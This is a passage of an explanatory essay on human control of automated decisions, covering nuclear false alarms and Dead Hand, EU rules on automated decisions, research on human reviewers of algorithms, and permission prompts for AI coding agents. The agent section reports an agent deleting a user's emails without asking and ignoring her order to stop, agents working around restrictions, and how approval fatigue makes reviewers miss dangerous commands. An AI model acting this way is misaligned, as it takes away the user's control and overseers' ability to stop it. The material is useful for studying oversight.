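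Petrov got it right because he had his own idea, independent of the machine, of what an American attack should look like. His reasoning would have failed if the satellite had shown five hundred missiles instead of five. His freedom to refuse was also more limited. Investigators later examined his conduct, and he believed they wanted to blame him for faults in hardware that the authorities had rushed into service.

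### Two thousand missiles that did not exist

American officers had faced that kind of false alarm three years earlier. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructs it from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first warning, the duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start their engines.

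NORAD, the command that received data from every warning satellite and radar, reported that no sensor had detected anything. The bomber crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and a Pentagon display began to show 200 submarine missiles. NORAD assessed the information as false at 2:40. Nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference anyway, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended at 2:58. Three days later the same fault recurred, and the crews started their engines again.

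The cause was a faulty 47-cent computer chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages that gave the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, and the chip inserted 2s into them at random.

Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees nothing, because operators follow checklists written by people who assumed that an attack could come at any minute. During one false alarm, officers gave weight to a screen of random numbers even though their satellite and radar data showed no attack. Podvig's criticism is a little harsh overall. According to a Senate report that he draws on, every command post was convinced that the data were wrong. Nobody brought in the president, and a bomber crew can always switch off its engines. His criticism of the delay is fair, though. The officers recognised the error but were slow to act on it, which would have mattered far more if someone had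 been waiting to decide on a launch within the same half hour.

### Perimeter

Requiring a person's approval to launch gives an enemy a reason to kill that person first, much as a drone's need for a video link gives an army a reason to jam that link. In the 1970s Soviet designers devised a system officially named Perimeter, which some people called Dead Hand, to retaliate even after a strike had killed the leadership.

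Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes the system from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio station a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station's equipment would then monitor for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If it detected both, it would compose a launch order and send it to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These would take off automatically and transmit the order during a half-hour flight over the country's missile fields. The missiles would then launch without any action by their own crews. In a test on 13 November 1984, one such rocket triggered the launch of a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka in the Russian far east.

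Accounts differ on what people still had to do. Blair writes that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, drew on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter. In Thompson's version, a high official first had to switch the system on. It then used seismic, radiation and pressure sensors to search for signs of a nuclear explosion, and checked whether its line to the general staff still worked. If the line was dead, the authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

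A team that only carries out procedures is like the guard who presses a button whenever a light turns green, whereas officers with the authority to launch could also refuse. Thompson's version is probably closer to the truth, since it came later and relies partly on the account of a man who built the system. David Hoffman also reports in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009) that the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Unlike Petrov, the officers in that bunker would have decided whether to launch, but they would have had less information than he did, with little beyond the sensor readings and nobody in Moscow to call.

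Two of Thompson's sources, Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who expects a first strike to destroy his ability to respond has to decide whether to launch before he knows the warning is real. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. In Zheleznyakov's words, this would "cool down all these hotheads". People who build a doomsday machine have an obvious motive to describe it this way, but the explanation fits the system's secrecy, because a secret system can reassure the leaders who know about it but cannot deter an enemy.

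Dead Hand also created a new way to start a war by mistake. RAND, an American research organisation, lists Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main scenarios for an unintended nuclear war.

The United States dealt with the same problem by letting more people make the decision. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some military commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This kept the decision with a person but increased the number of people who could make a mistake.

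### Why one mistake is too many

Perimeter could launch only after it detected explosions. A machine that launched on a warning alone would be far more dangerous, because false warnings are much more common than attacks. NORAD told the Senate inquiry that computer and communications faults produced false information two or three times a year. If a real attack came once a century, there would be about 250 such faults for each one.

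Engineers could eliminate most of these false alarms by requiring two kinds of sensor to agree, and a machine could apply that rule as well as a person. A modern AI model could even assess, as Petrov did, whether an attack with five missiles made sense. The argument for keeping the decision with a person therefore cannot depend on machines being too simple to detect an implausible warning.

A better argument is that people may not get the chance to correct an unforeseen failure after a nuclear launch. Boeing redesigned MCAS after two crashes, and the Army restricted Patriot's automatic mode after battery crews shot down two friendly aircraft. But nobody can recall a nuclear missile once the fault comes to light, and retaliation might kill the engineers who would have fixed it. The damage also has no natural limit, whereas a mistaken Patriot launch usually kills the people in one aircraft.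 A machine that made fewer mistakes than people could still be the worse choice if its rare mistakes were of this kind.

Requiring a person's approval makes not launching the default. If the officer is confused, asleep or cut off, no missile is launched. At the Maeslant Barrier, doing nothing would let the land flood in a storm surge, but with nuclear weapons it has been right every time so far, because every warning of a nuclear attack has been false. Waiting for approval delays retaliation, but this matters little if enough weapons would survive a first strike for the country to retaliate hours later.

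### When there are only minutes to decide

Some war planners assume that delay is dangerous. Missiles in silos cannot move and the enemy knows where they are, so the United States has long kept the option of launching them before an attack lands. Planners call this launch on warning.

In 1983, Soviet satellites gave perhaps 30 minutes of warning and ground radars 15. A missile from a nearby submarine may leave less time. During another false alarm, the Pentagon told William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, that a submarine had fired a missile off the coast of Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts that he wondered what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes".

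A president would have only part of the time before an attack arrives in which to decide. Suppose officers need ten minutes to assess a warning and missile crews need five to carry out an order. The president would have 15 minutes to decide if the attack arrives in 30 minutes, and no time if it arrives in 15. With so little time, a president can do little more than accept or reject what the screen shows and the advisers recommend, which is close to nominal approval.

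Handing the decision to a machine would save some of those minutes, but it would also remove the only check on a false alarm. It would be better for the United States to wait, because more than half of its deployed nuclear warheads are on submarines, which an enemy cannot easily find at sea. A president who waited might lose the silos but could still retaliate. Defenders of launch on warning reply that an enemy is less likely to target the silos if the missiles may be gone before the attack lands. That is a fair reason to keep an enemy unsure, but a poor one for acting on a warning that may be false.

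The case for waiting is weaker for a country with only a few missiles, all of them on land. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. Such a country has the strongest motive to remove people from the launch decision, but its sensors, which it would have to rely on instead, are probably the least dependable.

### What governments have promised

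The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. A defence law that Congress passed in December 2024 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires "positive human actions". Both leave the decision to the president, but only the review covers the information the president relies on.

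In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited China and Russia to promise never to let AI make the decision to use nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported. That September, 60 of about 100 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding pledge to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control. China did not sign it, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.

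Two months later, China changed its position. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's wording, quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser noted that the official Chinese summary included the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called the principle a good place to start.

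In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, urging nuclear-armed states to keep human control. More than a hundred countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against. The United States had already accepted the principle of human control, so it presumably did not want other countries to spell out what that principle requires.

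Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described is broader than the 2024 statement because it extends to conventional operations. It is also weaker, since a human can be "involved" without making the final decision, and Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks AsiaOne reported.

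No written statement after the talks included his account. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Until one of them does, the 2024 sentence remains the firmer commitment.

### What the promises leave open

Promising to keep launch decisions with people is easy if no leader wants to hand them to a machine. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to give up such decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader, may order a launch. That makes an AI with launch authority improbable, but AI could still affect the decision through the warnings and advice a leader receives.

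Podvig imagines the officers of June 1980 looking at an assessment by a sophisticated AI instead of a row of numbers. The real officers resolved the alarm by asking NORAD, whose staff could check the sensors. If NORAD's staff did not know how the AI had reached its conclusion, calling them might not resolve the alarm. An AI's mistake would also be more persuasive than a faulty chip's. The chip produced a count of 2,020 missiles that no sensor had detected, whereas a language model can give plausible reasons for a false conclusion. Officers may not even know that a machine wrote the assessment, as with the false report about a Chinese ship. A president who orders a launch on such advice has still kept every promise to leave the decision to a person.

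The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes a warning that language models are still too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" to analyse intelligence for nuclear decisions. It also objects to Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems. An enemy might attack a shared network to disrupt conventional forces, and the country under attack could mistake this for an attempt to disable its nuclear weapons. Human control over the launch would not correct this mistake, because the people in control would be the ones making it.

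Compliance is also very hard to verify. Satellites can photograph silos and bombers but not the software in a command bunker, and a government could change that software the day after an inspection. Outsiders may also fail to recognize a test. American intelligence tracked both missiles in the 1984 test of Perimeter, but according to Blair the test looked like an unremarkable exercise. Its purpose became clear only when people who knew the system talked about it.

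The lack of verification matters less here than in a treaty that limits the number of warheads, where a country can gain by cheating, because a government that lets a machine launch its missiles also endangers itself. A government would be most tempted to do this if it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

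*Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) accepts that governments will struggle to verify limits on AI, and recommends that they limit themselves. It describes AI as useful for planning and for predicting when equipment needs maintenance, and suggests that AI could also support human oversight. For example, a model might flag a warning based on a single sensor. This would help only if officers could still check the sensors when the model flagged nothing.

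Others worry more about speed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, sees a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in a launch. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes his view that speeding up nuclear decisions significantly would probably do more harm than good. Faster analysis could give a president more time to think, unless planners used the saved minutes to demand an earlier answer.

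A proposal in War on the Rocks, a defence website, would set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. The limit would apply to people and machines alike, so a government could not meet it merely by putting an officer in front of a screen. But nobody can measure such a small probability directly. No country has launched a nuclear weapon by accident in the 81 years since 1945, and by the usual statistical rule this shows only that the risk has been below about 3.7% a year. To show that the risk is lower than that, engineers would have to rely on models of how each part could fail, and such models leave out faults that nobody has thought of.

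The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. After the 1983 false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false readings from both angles at once. Governments could likewise require confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor before anyone asks a leader to decide, and show officers the raw readings beside any AI assessment. Podvig suggests that a checklist might include the option of not trusting the system at all.

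In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A call to the other government might help expose a false alarm, although a government planning a real attack would also deny it.

None of these measures gives a president much more time. Blair's 1993 proposal would, by taking nuclear forces off alert and storing warheads apart from missiles. It would also be easier to verify than a promise about software, since inspectors can see whether a missile carries a warhead. The main danger is that in a crisis both sides might race to put the warheads back. Governments could reduce this danger by removing warheads only from silo missiles and leaving submarines at sea armed, because a country that could still retaliate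 from the sea would have less reason to race.

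## European laws that require a human decision-maker

Banks, employers and public offices use software every day to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Unlike a mistaken nuclear launch, a mistake in these decisions usually harms one person at a time and can often be corrected later. The argument for a human decision therefore depends less on preventing disaster and more on what an institution owes the person it judges.

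Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone. Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not apply yet, will require companies to build certain AI systems so that people can oversee them.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 covers decisions that are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without any human intervention.

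Although the article gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) that it prohibits them in principle, even if nobody invokes the right. This matters because a rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision.

There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if European or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

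Article 22's main rule requires a person to take part before the decision is made. Under the exceptions, the machine can decide alone, and a person reviews the case only if somebody asks. A lender that showed automation was necessary for its contracts could automate every refusal and employ people only to handle complaints.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The word "solely" suggests that an organisation could easily avoid the prohibition by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The CJEU dealt with a version of this problem in the same judgment, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA gives banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved.

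A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

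If the court had accepted this argument, nobody would have been both required and able to give OQ a proper explanation. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. SCHUFA would not have owed her this information because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have provided it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

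The judges went through the three conditions in Article 22, and held first that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. The processing was automated, since software produced the score from personal data. The effect on OQ was significant, because the German court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It warned that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by treating the score as preparation for somebody else's decision.

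This was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The judgment is a good answer to nominal approval because it depends on what settles the outcome, regardless of whose name is on the letter. A bank clerk who refuses every applicant with a low score is in much the same position as the guard who fires a weapon whenever a light turns green.

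The test is still rather vague. A bank that refuses 99 out of 100 applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the score, but the judgment gives no threshold. A high rate of agreement does not prove that the clerk failed to think, because a careful clerk would usually agree with an accurate score. A bank could also lower the rate by telling its clerks to overturn some refusals at random, without giving any applicant a considered decision. A court therefore needs to know how the clerks decide as well as how often they agree with the score.

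The ruling also concerns scores that one company calculates and another uses. The same reasoning seems to apply to a bank that does its own scoring, but the court did not have to decide that. British law, which separated from the European version after Brexit, covers both situations more directly. Its test is whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* shows that anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, produced the result.

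The judgment still allows credit scores, but SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions. The only candidate was a German law that regulated the use of scores and did not mention their calculation. The CJEU left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether that law qualified.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that they would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seemed to agree in part, since their first compromise text dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing wording applies until those negotiations end. On 19 November, a coalition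 was still asking legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software that rates people's creditworthiness, ranks job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply such a system in a form that enables its overseers to do five things:

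- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each decision. A system may decide thousands of cases alone as long as a person can monitor it and step in. A lender could therefore comply with Article 14 and still break Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

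The list covers most of what a person needs to actually make the final decision, but it leaves out time. An official who must clear two hundred files a day could have all five abilities but no time to use them. Regulators could still object to such a workload, because the article also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively".

The point about automation bias is also weak, because an official can understand the bias and still be unable to tell a wrong score from a right one.

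Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

Suppose each verifier catches 80% of wrong matches. One verifier would let through 20 out of 100, and two would let through only four if their mistakes were independent. They may not be, because two strangers who look nearly identical could fool both verifiers, and a verifier who knows a colleague's conclusion may simply agree. The word "separately" should help with the second problem, but the act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

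The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under European or national law. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the second check where a mistake does the most harm. A border post that checks thousands of travellers a day might lack the staff for a second check, which is a fair reason to let travellers through on one person's confirmation but a poor reason to detain them on it.

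Article 14 is not binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the standards for how companies should comply were late. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

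A system already in service on the relevant date will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but private companies have no such deadline. A bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and never substantially redesigns it could therefore stay outside Article 14 indefinitely.

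### Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Both laws assume that a human reviewer improves the decision. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He wanted public bodies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

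Much of the research since then comes from American courts, where software estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear for trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, reports that judges who were shown recommendations from one widely used tool followed them 70% of the time, so they did not simply approve every recommendation. It also cites several studies from 2025 in which people often overrode AI recommendations.

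But a judge who often overrides a machine can look independent while making more errors than the machine would. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations to release or detain, and 100 are wrong. A judge who overrides 300 of the 1,000 at random will correct about 30 errors and introduce about 270 new ones, raising the total from 100 to about 340.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it did not have. These are estimates, since nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but they suggest that the choice of reviewer matters at least as much as the requirement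 to have one.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Wisconsin whose results were more favourable to human judgement. The trial compared bail decisions made with and without a risk score. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score alone would have made them less accurate. The two studies involve different courts and different software, so their findings can both be true, and neither supports a general claim that people or machines decide better.

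In laboratory experiments, algorithmic advice mostly has small effects. In a 2019 experiment described in *Man and machine*, participants changed their prediction about a defendant in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another experiment that year, Green and Chen found that people predicted more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

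A human check is most useful if it catches the worst errors. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If officials behave the same way, the applicants whom the software misjudges most would get the least help from a reviewer.

Better software can also make reviewers worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an experiment in which more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when given higher-quality AI, probably because they stopped making an effort. The paper also cites a study in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI, so the problem is not that recruiters always believe a computer.

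For many decisions about individuals, nobody can calculate a catch rate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* points out that college admissions weigh several aims that have no common measure, so there is no single correct answer. It proposes asking whether the same applicant would get a different decision if the software had given a different score. A bank could test its reviewers this way by giving them copies of old files with altered scores. If the decisions changed with the score, the reviewers would be passing the software's errors on to the applicants.

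### Why someone might be owed a human decision

Even a reviewer who does not improve accuracy might give people something they are owed, perhaps a hearing. OQ believed that some of her data were wrong, and she wanted somebody to consider this. Being heard cannot just mean having a complaint processed, because a language model can read a letter of complaint and reply to it. A human official can also be persuaded that the rule itself is unfair, and can raise this with a superior or refuse to apply the rule.

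Discretion matters most in unusual cases. A credit score groups a person with others who share certain characteristics. A woman might miss four payments while in hospital after an accident and pay on time afterwards. If the software has no field for accidents, it will treat her like anyone else who missed four payments. A loan officer who talks to her can see that the missed payments are a poor guide to whether she will pay in future.

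The law can also require a human official to give reasons and answer for them, so that the applicant can dispute the reasons and a court can examine them. But a clerk who has seen only a score can give no reason except that the score was low, so putting a person in charge achieves little here unless that person knows what went into the score. OQ's demand for information was therefore as important as the question of who had decided.

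The main objection to requiring a human decision-maker is that people can be less consistent and more biased than software. Two loan officers may treat the same file differently, and the same officer may decide differently before and after lunch. Discretion also leaves room for prejudice. In a study of how judges used risk scores in sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a defendant's race helped to predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. According to *Man and machine*, black defendants tended to get longer sentences, which suggests bias.

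The same study also shows why some departures are defensible. The software rated young people as higher risks because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges were often lenient to them. This leniency is an error if the only aim is to predict crime. But many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy, and the software was not designed to take blame into account.

Software can be biased too, and its consistency then makes the harm worse, because it applies the same bias to everyone in the same position. But software is easier to test than a person. An auditor can change an applicant's age or address and run the program again, whereas a loan officer given the altered file would remember the original. The objection is therefore strong for routine decisions based on a few clear facts, such as whether somebody has paid a fee. It is weaker when the decision involves judging a person's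 character or circumstances, since the relevant facts may not be in the data.

### Review on appeal

An institution can respect these interests without having a person approve every decision. It could let software decide and have a person reconsider any case where the applicant objects, which is roughly what Article 22 requires under its exceptions.

Suppose a lender's software refuses 20,000 applicants a year, and its reviewers have 7,500 hours between them. They would have 22.5 minutes for each case if they had to approve every refusal, but 7.5 hours if they reviewed only appeals and 5% of those applicants appealed. The reviewer of an appeal also learns from the applicant what the software got wrong. So appeals are probably better for giving people a hearing and for handling unusual cases, if the reviewer can see the reasons for the decision and has the authority to reverse it.

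But many people with good grounds will not appeal. Some do not know they can, and others lack the time, confidence or language skills. Job applicants may never learn that software rejected them. Nobody will appeal against a mistake in their favour. Reviewers could catch some of these errors by also checking a random sample of decisions.

Many organisations would rather have people review only the cases the software flags as uncertain. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, warns that oversight then depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent those reviewers are. If the software is confident but wrong about someone, no reviewer sees that person's file. The study tested one model on one task and did not observe any reviewers, so it does not show how often this happens. But the risk is a good reason to let people request a review even when the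 software is confident.

Appeals also come too late for some decisions. A man arrested because of a wrong face match has already lost his liberty by the time anyone hears his appeal, so it makes sense to require approval before the arrest. The same is true if an office stops a benefit that a family needs for this month's rent. The office could instead keep paying until a reviewer has decided. It would lose some money on people who turn out not to be entitled, but the family would not lose its home over a mistake corrected six weeks later.

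## AI agents that ask permission before they act

A programmer who uses an AI agent may have to approve actions every few seconds, nearly all of them harmless, while a reviewer who hears an appeal may have hours for one case.

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which Zhu and Cai call the harness. The model writes an action, such as a command to delete a file. The harness either carries it out at once or asks the user for permission first. The harness then passes the result back to the model, which writes the next action, and so on until the model signals that the task is finished.

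A safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking and did not stop when she told it to (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Her instruction was only text for the model to read. Agents have sometimes worked around restrictions, so the software around the model has to enforce a permission rule instead of relying on the agent to follow it, as Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose in *Agent-Native Applications*.

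### From reading a file to sending an email

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charged some customers twice, fix the fault, remove the duplicate payment records and write to the customers.

The agent starts by reading the shop's code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files without asking, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Reading changes nothing, so there is usually nothing to undo, but reading a file that contains passwords or customers' addresses may send them to the company that runs the model. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Almost all (98.1%) were more comfortable granting read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data.

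Next, the agent edits the code and runs a command to test it. The edit is easy to reverse, because programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code, but the command is harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so the developer would have to open the script to know what she was approving. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, follows a narrower rule. It needs approval for commands that use the network and for edits outside the project's folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

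The agent's next step is to delete the duplicate records. In a test copy of the database, a mistake does no harm. In the live one, the developer can recover only if she has a recent backup and notices the mistake in time. Codex always asks before an outside tool takes an action that the tool labels as destructive. Of the practitioners, 69.2% were less likely to allow a deletion, and 23.4% would never allow one. An agent had asked one of the interviewees for permission to delete the C drive, the main disk of a Windows computer.

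Finally, the agent asks to email the customers. Nobody can take back an email once a customer has read it. The request may also look fine when the message is not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files to this auditor, and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't see the problem without knowing what the agent did several steps earlier.

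### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off altogether.

Experienced users switch approval off more often. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. On this reading, users replace approval with a veto, which helps only while they are watching the screen.

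OpenAI has seen similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without asking, which permits almost anything. One settings file always let Codex start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

As with bank clerks who follow a credit score, people who approve most requests may still be thinking about each one. A better measure is the catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that people refuse. Anthropic measured this directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early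 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many requests, most of them harmless, pay less attention to each one. There are reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers, though. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. People who click through quickly also see more requests, which may explain part of the decline. And Anthropic was comparing the testers with an automatic checker it wanted to make the default. But even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

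The practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues partly recognise the problem. About half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approve by default. One interviewee said that approval defeats the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Asking for permission more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second system's reviewer may be clicking automatically by the three-hundredth request, although most people think that system is safer. The paper's results come from a model of attention, not from observing people, but Anthropic's testers behaved much as the model predicts.

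### Better requests and better reviewers

Reviewers also do badly because the request leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports and found that human review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people reject unsafe requests. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. With an ordinary request, people approved 55% of the unsafe actions. That fell to 32.5% when they could also see the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done. It fell to 24.2% when the request used the same facts but spelled out the consequence, for example that an attachment came from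 raw invoice rows.

The advantage of spelling out the consequence over showing the log could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. The benefit of giving people more information seems much less likely to be due to chance. But the median decision took 33 seconds with the consequence spelled out, compared with 16 for an ordinary request. The catch rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because a reviewer who finds that every other request is bad will stay suspicious, whereas a developer may see hundreds of good requests before a bad one.

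People do no better when they review an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Some defects caused a visible failure, while others passed the automatic checks that came with the task. Although the participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, they fixed just 28 of the 71 defects that passed them. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that the review was good.

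People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The samples are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

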